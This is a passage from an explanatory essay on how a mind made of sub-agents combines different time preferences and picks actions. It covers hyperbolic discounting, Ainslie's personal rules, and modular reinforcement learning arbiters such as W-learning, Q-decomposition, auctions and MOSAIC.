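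Jackson and Yariv also show which way the inconsistency runs when the whole adds up its members' utilities. If the members differ only in patience, the whole is always more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones, a pattern known as *present bias*. In the example, the average multiplies a reward's worth by 0.725 for the first step of delay but by 0.949 for the eleventh. If there are very many members, with discount factors spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is

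∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t)

The graph of this function is a hyperbola, so this is an example of *hyperbolic discounting*. Majority voting does not solve the problem, because three members with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 can produce the same kind of cycle as thirst, hunger and tiredness did.

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked volunteers to choose on behalf of other people. Coloured tokens stood for food or money at different times. A recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Three quarters of the volunteers made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Nobody had to wait for anything, so the volunteers' own impatience cannot easily explain this. The experiment shows that combining consistent preferences is enough to produce present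 bias. Jackson and Yariv suggest that people's ordinary impatience might arise the same way, though the experiment does not show this, and they cite brain studies in which separate processes seem to respond differently to the timing of rewards.

### Keeping the first plan

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too strict. In the usual sense, a mind is time consistent if tomorrow it still prefers the plan it prefers today. A mind is *time invariant* if it ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date. A single sub-agent with a constant discount factor has both properties, but a mind that gives weight to sub-agents with different discount factors can have only one. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their mixed minds must be time inconsistent.

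The mind can be consistent without a dictator if the weights can change with the date. Millner and Heal prove that only one pattern of change keeps a weighted sum consistent. Each sub-agent's starting weight must be multiplied by its discount factor once for every step that has passed, and the weights must then be rescaled to add up to 1. This makes the patient sub-agent's relative weight grow by a factor of 1.9 each step.

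Those growing weights seem less troubling if we suppose that each sub-agent cares about its whole life, including the past, and discounts everything from the same starting date. Constant weights then lead to exactly the same choices. The impatient sub-agent has little influence later because nearly everything it cared about happened early on.

Millner and Heal think a lasting group has good reason to give up time invariance, but that time invariance may be realistic when a new generation takes over the decisions. Either case could reasonably describe a mind. If today's hunger and next week's hunger belong to one lasting sub-agent, it may be fair to hold that sub-agent to the original plan. But if next week's hunger is a new need that should count separately, the plan binds it to an agreement made before it arose.

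### What the mind has to remember

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies the same problem in reinforcement learning, using a person who can either work or play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these totals:

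| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the person does the same calculation and gets the same answer, so they play forever, which has the lowest total of the four.

Pitis proves that no Markov reward can solve this in general, assuming conditions like Harsanyi's and that both the sub-agents and the whole are time consistent. The earlier example of sub-agents with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95 shows why these assumptions conflict. If the impatient sub-agent ranks two plans equally but the patient one does not, the whole's preference between them depends only on the patient one. Putting the same extra step before both plans must then multiply the difference in their values by 0.95. If only the impatient sub-agent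 distinguishes two plans, the same step must multiply the difference by 0.5. But the Markov reward theorem allows only one multiplier for each step.

The solution is to store a weight for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one step, the procrastinator's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then working is now worth 2.68, and starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the person starts work. The discount factors here are constant, so the weights depend only on how much time has passed, and the mind only needs to keep track of that. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on the situation and the action, in which case the mind has to keep a running record of the weights.

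With this memory, the mind has one value function, which assigns a value to each combination of a situation and a set of stored weights. A mind that maximises this function never reverses its plan, but its reward now depends on when the food arrives as well as how much there is. If the two-discounter mind uses 0.95 as its overall discount factor, 10 units of food count as a reward of 10 at the start but only about 5 after ten steps, because the impatient sub-agent's half has shrunk almost to zero. At that point, the 12 units one step later are worth 5.70, so the mind waits.

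Pitis's axioms allow more than one value function, even once the units are fixed, because they determine the ratios between the sub-agents' weights but not the overall discount factor. The mind could use the highest of its sub-agents' discount factors, as above, or rescale the weights to add up to 1 at every step. Both methods lead to the same choices, but they give different comparisons of how well off the mind is at different times. The value function also depends on when the mind was created. A second mind with the same two sub-agents, created ten steps later, would take the 10 that the first mind refuses, even if both had identical bodies and faced identical food.

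Pitis doubts that a mind should keep its first plan forever, since this lets its preferences at one moment control everything that follows. He suggests *historical discounting*, in which the mind mixes its stored weights with fresh ones at each step. The mind loses some consistency, but its old preferences gradually lose their influence. He tests this on a procrastinator whose tastes change over ten steps, from wanting to play all the time to wanting to play once every ten steps. When the stored weights make up 90% of the mixture, the person plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the person's first preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for following the first plan forever and 2.635 for having no memory.

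### Bargaining with future selves

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, explains preference reversals without sub-agents that have different discount factors. In his account, a single person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward of size A after a delay of D is worth

A/(1 + kD)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, describes Ainslie's finding from the early 1980s that many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but do not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine months.

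Ainslie sees the conflict as one between a person's selves at different times. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a man who plans each morning to be productive in the evening but prefers a drink when the afternoon comes. To carry out his plans, he has to get through the hours when he prefers drinking. Since his morning self cannot give orders to his afternoon self, Ainslie argues that the two have to bargain.

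The bargaining works because the man can treat today's choice as one of a series. Suppose a drink is worth 10 immediately, an evening's work is worth 18 one step later, and k is 1. He faces this choice today, and again five and ten steps from now.

| | Drink | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| In five steps | 1.67 | 2.57 |
| In ten steps | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| Total | 12.58 | 13.07 |

He drinks if he considers only today, but works if he believes that today's choice will settle all three. Two choices would not be enough, because the totals would then be 11.67 for drinking and 11.57 for working. Grouping choices like this cannot help someone with a constant discount factor, because if they prefer today's drink to tonight's work, they also prefer every later drink to the work that would follow it.

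Today's choice can determine the man's later ones because he uses it to predict what he will do. If he drinks today, he has reason to expect he will drink next time too, so one drink puts at risk everything he hoped to gain from the later evenings. Ainslie calls the resulting policies *personal rules* and compares them to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the person's successive selves as the players. Each self would do best to drink today while all the later ones work, but it expects them to do the same as it does.

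A rule therefore holds only as long as the person believes in it. In the example, working today is worth 1 less to the man than drinking, and working on the two later evenings is worth about 1.5 more in total. Working today is worthwhile only if it raises his chance of working on each of those evenings by at least 67 percentage points. If he drinks once, he may lose confidence that his choices predict one another. He then has less to lose by drinking next time, which makes another lapse more likely, so a single lapse can end a rule that had held for years.

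Exceptions also put rules at risk. If the man decides that his birthday doesn't count, he can drink without expecting to drink tomorrow, but he may soon find other days that don't count. A rule against drinking at all can be easier to keep than a rule against drinking too much, because it leaves him less room to argue about whether he has broken it. Ainslie also thinks rules can do harm. People may become rigid because they are afraid to make any exception, or protect a rule by deciding that some part of their life is beyond their control.

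If Ainslie is right, we cannot always predict what a person will do from the rewards on offer. Given the same drinks and the same work, a man will keep or break his rule depending on which he expects to do. A reward function that describes his choices would have to include his beliefs about himself.

Ainslie says this process needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. But personal rules are not evidence against such centres, because the mind with two discounters could use them too. If it faced the choice between 10 and 12 every five steps, it would wait for the 12 provided it believed that its current choice would also settle the next four.

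### Discounting as caution

Hyperbolic discounting may not be a weakness. A promised reward can fail to arrive, for example because another animal eats the food first or a debtor goes bankrupt. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the reward is lost, given that it has not been lost yet. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the reward survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), so a reasonable animal should discount at a constant rate.

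Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an animal that doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose its uncertainty takes the form of an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more probable than high ones. The chance that the reward survives is then the average over all possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is Ainslie's curve. If a promise has already lasted a long time, the hazard is probably low, so waiting a little longer adds little risk. If k is 1, the chance of surviving one step, e^(−λ), is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, as were the discount factors of Jackson and Yariv's members. Averaging over one mind's hypotheses about the hazard then gives exactly the same curve as averaging over those patient and impatient members.

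Some experiments support a link between discounting and uncertainty. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with delay. Those whose estimates fell faster discounted more steeply, as Sozou's theory predicts, but this correlation could also arise if impatient people feel that delays are longer. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, 45 participants discounted more steeply under volatile conditions than under stable ones. This is stronger evidence that uncertainty affects discounting, but it does not show that uncertainty causes preference reversals.

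Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's theory predicts the opposite of a reversal. Suppose an animal with k equal to 1 plans to pass up 10 units of food at step ten for 12 units at step eleven. If both rewards are still available at step ten, the animal has learned that the hazard is probably low. The chance that the larger reward will last one more step is now 11/12, so waiting is worth 11 units. Had the animal faced the same choice at the start, the chance would have been ½ and waiting would have been worth 6. The animal becomes more patient as the food approaches, so it keeps to its plan.

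Suppose the two-discounter mind's 0.5 and 0.95 are equally likely hypotheses about the chance that a reward survives each step. After ten steps without a loss, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of 0.95 by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. The resulting weights are the same ones that keep a mind with two sub-agents to its first plan. A mind that is uncertain about one fact should shift its weights this way as it learns, but sub-agents that merely want different things have no such reason to give up their influence.

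Dasgupta and Maskin say that writers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean two things. The first is that a person choosing on a single day is more patient about two distant rewards than about two near ones. The second is that a person changes their mind about the same two rewards as the rewards get closer. Ainslie's finding about $50 and $100, as Said describes it, is an example of the first, which Sozou can explain. The drinker who abandons his morning plan every afternoon is an example of the second, which is harder to explain.

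Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that uncertainty about when a reward will arrive could make even that kind of change sensible. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. At first the bird prefers the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As time passes and nothing ripens, the chance of an early crop shrinks, and that chance had added more to the value of the blackberries. Eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries, which are due sooner. Evolution could have given animals an urge to switch in this way, which misleads them when they know exactly when each reward will arrive.

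People's efforts to restrict their own future choices are better evidence of a real conflict. Dasgupta and Maskin mention people who save in Christmas accounts that they cannot easily draw on, and experiments in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to a larger, later reward. An animal that expected to change its mind only for good reasons would gain nothing by preventing the change.

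## How can control go to the sub-unit with the most at stake?

A mind has to act at every moment, whether or not its sub-agents agree. In *modular reinforcement learning*, each sub-unit learns the value of every action from rewards for its own need alone, and a rule uses those values to choose one action.

### Three rules for one choice

Suppose a mouse can eat fruit (a), drink water (b) or drink milk (c). A unit's loss is the value of its favourite action minus the value of the action the mouse takes.

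| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger's value | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Thirst's value | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Sum | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Hunger's loss | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Thirst's loss | 7 | 0 | 4 |

The simplest rule gives control to the unit with the highest single value, as in an auction. Thirst values water at 11 and hunger values fruit at 10, so the mouse drinks water. If the rule adds the units' values instead, fruit has the highest total, 14. A third rule minimises the largest loss to any unit. Thirst loses 7 with fruit and hunger loses 10 with water, but neither loses more than 5 with milk, so the mouse drinks milk.

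Maximising a weighted sum could never have led to milk, whatever positive weights were used. A coin toss between fruit and water would be worth 5 to hunger and 7.5 to thirst, which is as good as milk for hunger and better for thirst, so either fruit or water must score higher than milk. The smallest-loss rule does slightly worse on average, but it limits how badly either unit can do each time.

If all of thirst's values are multiplied by three, thirst still prefers water to milk and milk to fruit, and a mouse with only a thirst unit would behave as before. But the sums become 22, 33 and 26, so the summing rule switches from fruit to water. The smallest-loss rule switches from milk to water. The highest-bid rule still picks water, but only because thirst already had the highest bid. Tripling hunger's values instead would have switched it to fruit.

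Another weakness of the highest-bid rule is that adding 5 to each of hunger's values raises its top bid to 15, so hunger wins even though all its losses stay the same. All three rules therefore need a common scale, which the units' separate preferences do not provide.

### W-learning

Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist, proposed a way for units to learn what they have at stake in *W-learning* (1995). In each situation, every unit suggests its favourite action with a weight, W, and the animal obeys the unit with the highest weight. Every other unit then moves its weight towards the loss it has just suffered:

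loss = Q(x, a) − [r + γ max Q(y, b)]

Here Q(x, a) is the return the unit expected in situation x if the animal took its suggested action a. The bracket represents what happened instead. It combines the reward r that the unit received with the value of the new situation y, which the unit judges by its best action b there. The difference between the two is a prediction error with the sign reversed. Ordinary learning shrinks such errors towards zero, but this one can settle at a positive number because the unit keeps losing return whenever another unit is in control.

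The unit in control does not change its weight. If it did, its weight would fall, because it suffers no loss while in control. A rival would then overtake it, and control would pass back and forth forever.

Suppose the mouse's thirst is in control. Hunger loses 10 each time the mouse drinks, so hunger's weight climbs towards 10 and hunger takes over. Thirst then loses 7 each time the mouse eats, which is not enough to win control back. The mouse eats fruit, although milk would have made the worst loss smaller, because neither unit ever suggests milk.

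In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, Humphrys treats W-learning as an approximation to the smallest-loss rule. The full rule requires units that share a list of actions and can value each other's suggestions, whereas a W-learning unit only needs to observe what happens to it when it is not in control. He also considers choosing the action that gives the worst-off unit the highest value, in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice. Under that rule, a unit with very low values for every action would dominate the choice. Measuring each unit's loss relative to its own best action avoids this problem.

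Considering losses also allows one unit to take a slightly worse action that helps another. Suppose one unit values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and a second unit values them at 0 and 0.9. The highest-bid rule picks the first action, which has no value to the second unit. W-learning picks the second action, and the first unit loses only 0.1.

The highest-bid rule would give the second unit control if that unit's values were multiplied by more than 1.22. But Humphrys points out in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* that the units may swap roles in another situation. If the numbers are the same with the roles reversed, the second unit gives way only if its multiplier is below 0.82, so no fixed multiplier works in both situations.

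### The house robot

Humphrys compared several rules in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996), using a simulated robot that had to vacuum a house, put out fires, watch strangers and stay out of the family's way. The robot earned 1 point for picking up dirt and 5 for putting out a fire, and lost points for things like leaving a fire burning.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
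|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.612 |
| W-learning, with each unit sensing only what it needs | 13.446 |
| Separate units with a switch that learns which to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, with weights based on the full situation | 14.871 |
| Highest single value | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

In the negotiated version, units calculate their losses immediately instead of learning them over time. A randomly chosen unit starts as the leader, and the unit with the largest loss replaces it if that loss exceeds the leader's weight. This repeats until no other unit's loss exceeds the leader's weight. With eight units, the process took an average of 2.3 rounds.

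These results concern how easy the task is to learn. The single learner scored below even the hand-written program, so it was far from the best possible policy. No collection of units could beat a perfect maximiser of the robot's points. Humphrys also used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to find good reward sizes for the units in every modular system except the one with the learned switch. That extra search may explain part of those systems' advantage, but it cannot explain why the system with the learned switch scored more than twice as much as the single learner.

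W-learning did not clearly beat the highest-bid rule. Humphrys thinks there were few chances for useful detours in the house, because actions that were similar for one unit tended to be similar for the others too.

### Where could a common scale come from?

The genetic search gave Humphrys's units a common scale by keeping the combinations of reward sizes that made the whole robot score well. In the best negotiated system, one unit received a reward of 1.00 for identifying a human, and another received 0.34 for putting out a fire, but the whole robot's score gave 5 points for the fire and none for the identification. The reward sizes were therefore settings that made the units work well together, not measures of how important each task was. Evolution could have set the relative strengths of an animal's needs in the same way.

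*On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) argues that without an outside standard of this kind, no ideal arbiter exists for units with conflicting goals. Its impossibility result draws on social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's theorem. Voters in Arrow's theorem only rank their options, whereas these units also give each option a numerical value. But these values don't help the arbiter compare units if the choice should stay the same when all of one unit's values are tripled.

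One remedy is to rescale each unit's values so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Tripling thirst's values then changes nothing. In the mouse's case, fruit scores 1 for hunger and 0 for thirst, water scores 0 and 1, and milk scores 0.5 and 0.43. Fruit and water tie with sums of 1.

If the mouse also has a fourth option, licking salt, worth 0 to hunger and −10 to thirst, then thirst's worst option is much worse than before. Thirst's rescaled value for fruit therefore rises from 0 to 0.67, while its value for water stays at 1. The sums are now 1.67 for fruit and 1 for water, so an option that neither unit wants has broken the tie. Like the Borda count, this method violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on other options.

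Bhat and colleagues suggest treating arbitration as scheduling instead, with explicit trade-offs between units. For example, a schedule could give hunger two turns for every turn thirst gets, without comparing their rewards. Something still has to set that ratio. In a computer program the programmer can do it, but in an animal it would have to be evolution or learning.

### When the sum is exactly right

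*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a system in which each unit has its own reward and reports its value for every action to an arbiter, which picks the action with the largest sum. Under some conditions, this summing rule selects the same actions as a single reward-maximising agent.

Suppose the whole mouse's reward at each step is a food reward plus a water reward, and both units use the same discount factor. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so for any policy

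Q(x, a) = E[Σ γᵗ(food reward + water reward)] = Q_hunger(x, a) + Q_thirst(x, a)

This works only if both units evaluate the policy the whole mouse actually follows, including the steps where the other unit is in control. The first two conditions can also fail, because Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic drive usually does not split into a separate reward for each need, and impatient and patient sub-agents do not share a discount factor.

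Whether a unit evaluates the right policy depends on how it learns. In Sarsa, a unit updates its value for an action towards r + γQ(y, b), where b is the action the animal actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars show that if every unit learns this way, the system reaches the best policy for the total reward. In Q-learning, a unit instead uses the next action it values most, as though it would control every action from then on.

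To see how this can go wrong, suppose a mouse stands midway between food and water. Food is worth 10 to one sub-unit, and water is worth 10 to another, but going to either makes the other disappear. The mouse can also wait, which brings no reward and leaves it with the same choice one step later. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Go to food | Go to water | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger's value | 10 | 0 | 9 |
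| Thirst's value | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Each unit values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it assumes its preferred action will be taken at the next step. Both assumptions can't be true, but the arbiter adds the two 9s and the mouse waits. At the next step the sums are the same, so the mouse waits forever, like Buridan's ass. This happens for any discount factor above 0.5.

With Sarsa, both units would learn that endless waiting is worth nothing, and the mouse would move. If it settled on going to the food, the hunger unit would still assign waiting a value of 9, but the thirst unit would assign it 0. Waiting would then total 9, less than the 10 for going to the food immediately.

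Q-learning can avoid the error too, if each unit estimates the value of the next situation using the action with the highest total value across all units, rather than the action that is best for that unit alone. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use a variant of Q-learning that provably reaches the best policy with correct values for each part of the reward. They want to explain an agent's decisions by showing how much each type of reward contributed.

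W-learning's formula for a loss relies on the same mistaken assumption. It values the next situation as if the losing unit will be in control from then on, so a unit that will lose many times in a row underestimates what it has at stake.

### Do divided learners do better?

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested the summing rule on a simulated animal with four bodily needs, living on a grid with a different resource in each corner. The animal could observe only its own square, the eight squares around it and the levels of its needs. Each level began at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so the animal could not stay in one corner for long without neglecting the other three needs. Each simulation lasted 30,000 steps.

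The researchers compared a single learner, which received one reward for reducing the combined drive, with a system of four units. Each unit received the same observations as the single learner, but its reward depended only on its own need. Each system had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used a discount factor of 0.5, which had worked best for the single learner.

All the animals began by moving at random, then gradually made fewer random moves. The single learner performed better when this random phase was longer, up to 10,000 steps. With a random phase of only one step, the divided system matched or outperformed the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the units provides a form of exploration. For example, when the hunger unit takes the animal to food, the thirst unit learns about places it would never have chosen to visit.

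Halfway through another set of simulations, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the animals had experienced. The single learners then regulated the other three needs less well and did not clearly recover, while the divided animals kept those needs steady. The fuller journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in changing environments and finds that the divided system still coped as the number of needs increased.

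However, the two systems in the 2022 experiment had slightly different goals. With the exponents the researchers chose, each unit's drive was the square of its distance from the set point, so together the units were reducing a sum of squares. The single learner was reducing the square root of a sum of fourth powers, which gives more weight to the largest shortage. Some of the difference in their results may therefore have come from the reward rather than from dividing the learner. Training a single learner on the sum of the four units' rewards would separate these explanations.

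The needs also shared the same set point, starting level and rate of decline, which gave them a common scale that real needs may lack. The units used Q-learning, so each learned values as if it would control all future actions. A discount factor of 0.5 reduces the resulting error, but longer-term planning would increase it.

### Bidding for control

In a newer test, *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) use an auction to control a simulated robot that feeds wandering cats. Up to eight cats wait at once, and each disappears if the robot takes too long to reach it. Every cat has its own unit, which suggests a move and bids for control. The highest bidder controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, and then the units bid again.

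Selfish units have a reason to exaggerate their bids, so the auction subtracts a penalty proportional to a unit's bid from its reward. The penalty applies only to the winner in one version and to every bidder in the other. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the penalty, all the units overbid and performance suffered. When they made it too large, the units tended not to bid.

A unit's *control gain* is the difference between its expected return if it wins the next period of control and if it loses. In the example with fruit and water, hunger's gain is 10 and thirst's is 7, the same stakes that determined the winner in W-learning. If only the winner pays its bid, the unit with the largest gain wins in any equilibrium where units do not randomise their bids, provided its lead is large enough and the bidding limit is not too low. If every unit pays its bid and there are at least three bidders, the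 units have to randomise. With gains of 10 and 7, and all the others lower, the leading unit wins with probability 1 − 7/(2 × 10), or 65%.

The researchers also tested the auction on two Atari games, treating each enemy ship as a separate goal. The table gives average scores over ten training runs. For the cats, the score is the number fed minus the number that disappeared, and the single learner's result is the best of three versions.

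| Method | Cats | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, everyone pays | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single learner | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |
| W-learning with neural networks | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

Shabadi and Mallik attribute W-learning's poor results to losses that were too small to distinguish the units. This fits the flaw in W-learning's formula, which calculates each unit's loss as if that unit will be in charge from then on. This makes the loss from a moment without control small over a long task.

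The single learner came closest to the auction in Air-raid, where the systems received four frames at a time. In Assault they received only one, which may have made it hard for the single learner to connect a shot with a later hit. The auction's lead in Assault may therefore be partly due to this limited input.

Giving control to the most urgent unit can also reduce the total reward. If one cat is about to leave and the others are gathered in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the lone cat even though feeding the group would earn more. Humphrys had the opposite worry, that if values are added up, the mild preferences of many units can outweigh those of one that is about to lose its goal permanently.

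The auction does not create a common scale either. A unit whose rewards were three times as large would gain three times as much from winning, so it could bid more. This problem does not arise for the cat units, because they are copies of one another with the same rewards, but it can arise for units that differ, such as hunger and thirst.

### A selector in the brain

The neuroscientists Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney have proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select between competing signals for action. Many brain systems can signal for control of the muscles, but the body can usually act on only one signal at a time. On this account, the basal ganglia suppress every competing system except the one with the strongest signal. If a predator appears while an animal is eating, the threat system's signal grows until the basal ganglia release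 that system and suppress the feeding system instead.

Suppressing the losing units could explain why the mice that Richman and colleagues studied, which were both hungry and thirsty, ate and drank in runs. Suppose the hunger signal is 6, the thirst signal is 5, and each mouthful of food or water lowers the matching signal by 1. If the stronger signal always wins and a tie leaves control where it is, the mouse switches after every two mouthfuls. If the selector also subtracts 3 from the signal of the unit not in control, the thirst signal counts as only 2 while the mouse is eating, so the mouse eats five mouthfuls before it drinks.

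This could be the switching penalty missing from the homeostatic drive formula. The figure of 3 is arbitrary, but researchers might be able to test the idea by measuring the suppression directly. Richman and colleagues' own model reproduced the animals' behaviour without separate bidders.

### Weakness of will

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on minds made of sub-agents, uses competing bids to explain weakness of will. People often fail to change a habit even though they say they know changing it would be better. Sotala argues that only some of their sub-units favour the change, so the mind as a whole does not know this. The other sub-units remain unconvinced, and their bids are stronger.

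His example is someone who looks at their phone whenever they are bored. Boredom triggers the old habit, which bids for control and usually wins before the person notices. To smile and let their mind wander instead, they first have to learn to notice the urge, which gives a more deliberate sub-unit a chance to bid for the alternative. If the new behaviour feels better, learning strengthens its bids until it can win without help. Imagining the benefits of a change can also bring in other sub-units with a stake in those benefits. Someone trying to exercise might picture becoming strong.

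Some bids carry extra weight because they come from what Internal Family Systems calls protectors, parts that try to prevent a repeat of something painful. Sotala imagines a man named Eric who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. As an adult, he has one protector that makes him agree to every request, which leaves him no time for himself. A second keeps him away from people who might ask for things, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Each protector deals with a problem that the previous one left unsolved, so each part of Eric's behaviour makes sense even though he is miserable.

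Sotala argues that this competition carries out a rough expected-utility calculation. A sub-unit's bid reflects its estimate of how likely an action is to help, and the brain gives more weight to bids about important concerns. This requires the brain to add together the bids for each action, as his exercise example assumes. If the basal ganglia selected the action with the strongest single bid, several mild reasons to exercise could lose to one strong reason to stay on the sofa. The calculation also depends on weights that suit the person's present life, whereas the weight of Eric's fear of disagreement suited his childhood home.

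Ainslie explains similar failures differently. His drinker can know every relevant fact and still give in when a drink is close. Sotala expects habits to change fairly easily once the new behaviour is clearly better and no protector blocks it. Clear evidence that a habit is harmful should therefore help more on Sotala's account than on Ainslie's. But if someone with such evidence relapsed anyway, Sotala could say one of their sub-units was still unconvinced. To rule that out, a researcher would need a way to measure the sub-units' bids before the person acts.

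## How can control go to the sub-unit that predicts best?

Lifting a full carton of milk takes more force than lifting an empty one. If one sub-unit can handle full cartons and another empty ones, control should go to the one that suits the carton being lifted. Some models do this by favouring the sub-unit with the most accurate recent predictions. When sub-units predict the same movement, their errors are already in the same units, whereas bids based on value need a common scale for different needs.

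### Paired predictors and controllers

The neuroscientists Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed such a model, called MOSAIC, in 1998. In *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (2001), Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato extended it and ran the first full simulations. Each module pairs a predictor with a controller. The predictor receives the arm's current state and a copy of the command sent to the muscles, and forecasts what the arm will do next. The controller receives the current state and the desired next state, and produces a command.

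At each moment, the model compares every module's forecast with what actually happened. If a module's error is e, its share of control is proportional to

exp(−e²/2σ²)

Suppose two modules have errors of 1 and 2, and σ is 1. Their scores are 0.607 and 0.135, which give them shares of 0.82 and 0.18. The constant σ sets how much errors count, so it plays the same role as precision in predictive processing. If σ is 2, the shares are 0.59 and 0.41, and if σ is 0.5, the first module gets more than 99% of control.

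These errors are available only once the arm starts to move. Before that, another part of each module uses cues such as the object's shape to give the module a starting share. The model multiplies this share by the module's score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1, as in Bayes' rule. If the cue favours the second module by 0.8 to 0.2, the products are 0.121 and 0.108, so the shares become 0.53 and 0.47.

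The arm receives an average of all the controllers' commands, weighted by their shares. The shares also determine how much each module learns. A module that happens to predict heavy objects slightly better than the others learns more from heavy objects, so it gradually specialises in them.

In one simulation, a hand followed a set path for 30 seconds while the object it held changed every 5 seconds. The three objects differed in mass, springiness and resistance to movement. Three modules started with random settings, so each had about a third of the control and the hand followed the path badly. After 200 runs, each module had specialised in one object, and its predictor had learned the object's mass to within about 0.2%.

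Haruno and colleagues then tested a misleading cue. The model had learned to associate one shape with the lightest object and another with the heaviest. When the heaviest object appeared with the lightest object's shape, the module for light objects took control before the movement began. Its predictions soon failed, and the module for heavy objects replaced it.

Noise can make a share based only on the latest error jump around. Haruno and colleagues therefore built a version that also learns how likely each object is to follow another, and sets σ automatically. When the object changed every 200 steps, this version's final error was between 32% and 44% of the simpler version's, depending on the starting settings. When the object changed every 50 steps, it did slightly worse than the simpler version.

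Sharing control also helps with unfamiliar objects. Haruno and colleagues gave a model with four trained modules a new object whose physical properties mixed those of the four familiar objects in proportions of 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30. The modules' average shares of control were 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, and the hand followed the path about as well as with familiar objects. People seem to blend in a similar way. The paper describes an experiment by Vetter and Wolpert in which people learned to point at a target with both normal and rotated visual feedback. When they were unsure which kind applied, they pointed between the two learned directions.

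Every controller in MOSAIC works towards the same desired state, which comes from outside the modules. The modules have no aims of their own, so on the definitions used here they are sub-units but not sub-agents. Control can therefore pass between them without changing the system's goal.

### When the goal changes too

Choosing modules by how well they predict movement does not work if the goal can also change. Sugimoto, Haruno and colleagues (2012) showed this with a simulated pendulum in *MOSAIC for Multiple-Reward Environments*. A learner had to swing the pendulum up and hold it leaning left or right, sometimes in wind. The learner was not told which side would earn the reward or whether there was wind. The table shows the total reward that three systems earned by the end of training.

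| | Left, no wind | Right, no wind | Left, wind | Right, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner | 2.7 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Modules chosen by predictions of movement | −2.8 | 6.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Modules chosen by errors in value | 7.4 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The pendulum's physics are the same whichever side is rewarded, so the second system used the same module for both goals when there was no wind. That module learned to swing the pendulum to the right, and it kept doing so when the reward was on the left.

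The third system, the researchers' own, has separate predictors for movement and reward, and each controller has a value function. A controller's share of control depends on its value error, which compares the return it predicted with what followed, as the losses in W-learning do. A controller trained to swing right soon makes large value errors when the reward is on the left, so it loses control.

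*From internal models toward metacognitive AI* proposes that a network in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, similarly selects modules using both mismatches within each pair of models and errors in predicting reward.

### Habit and planning

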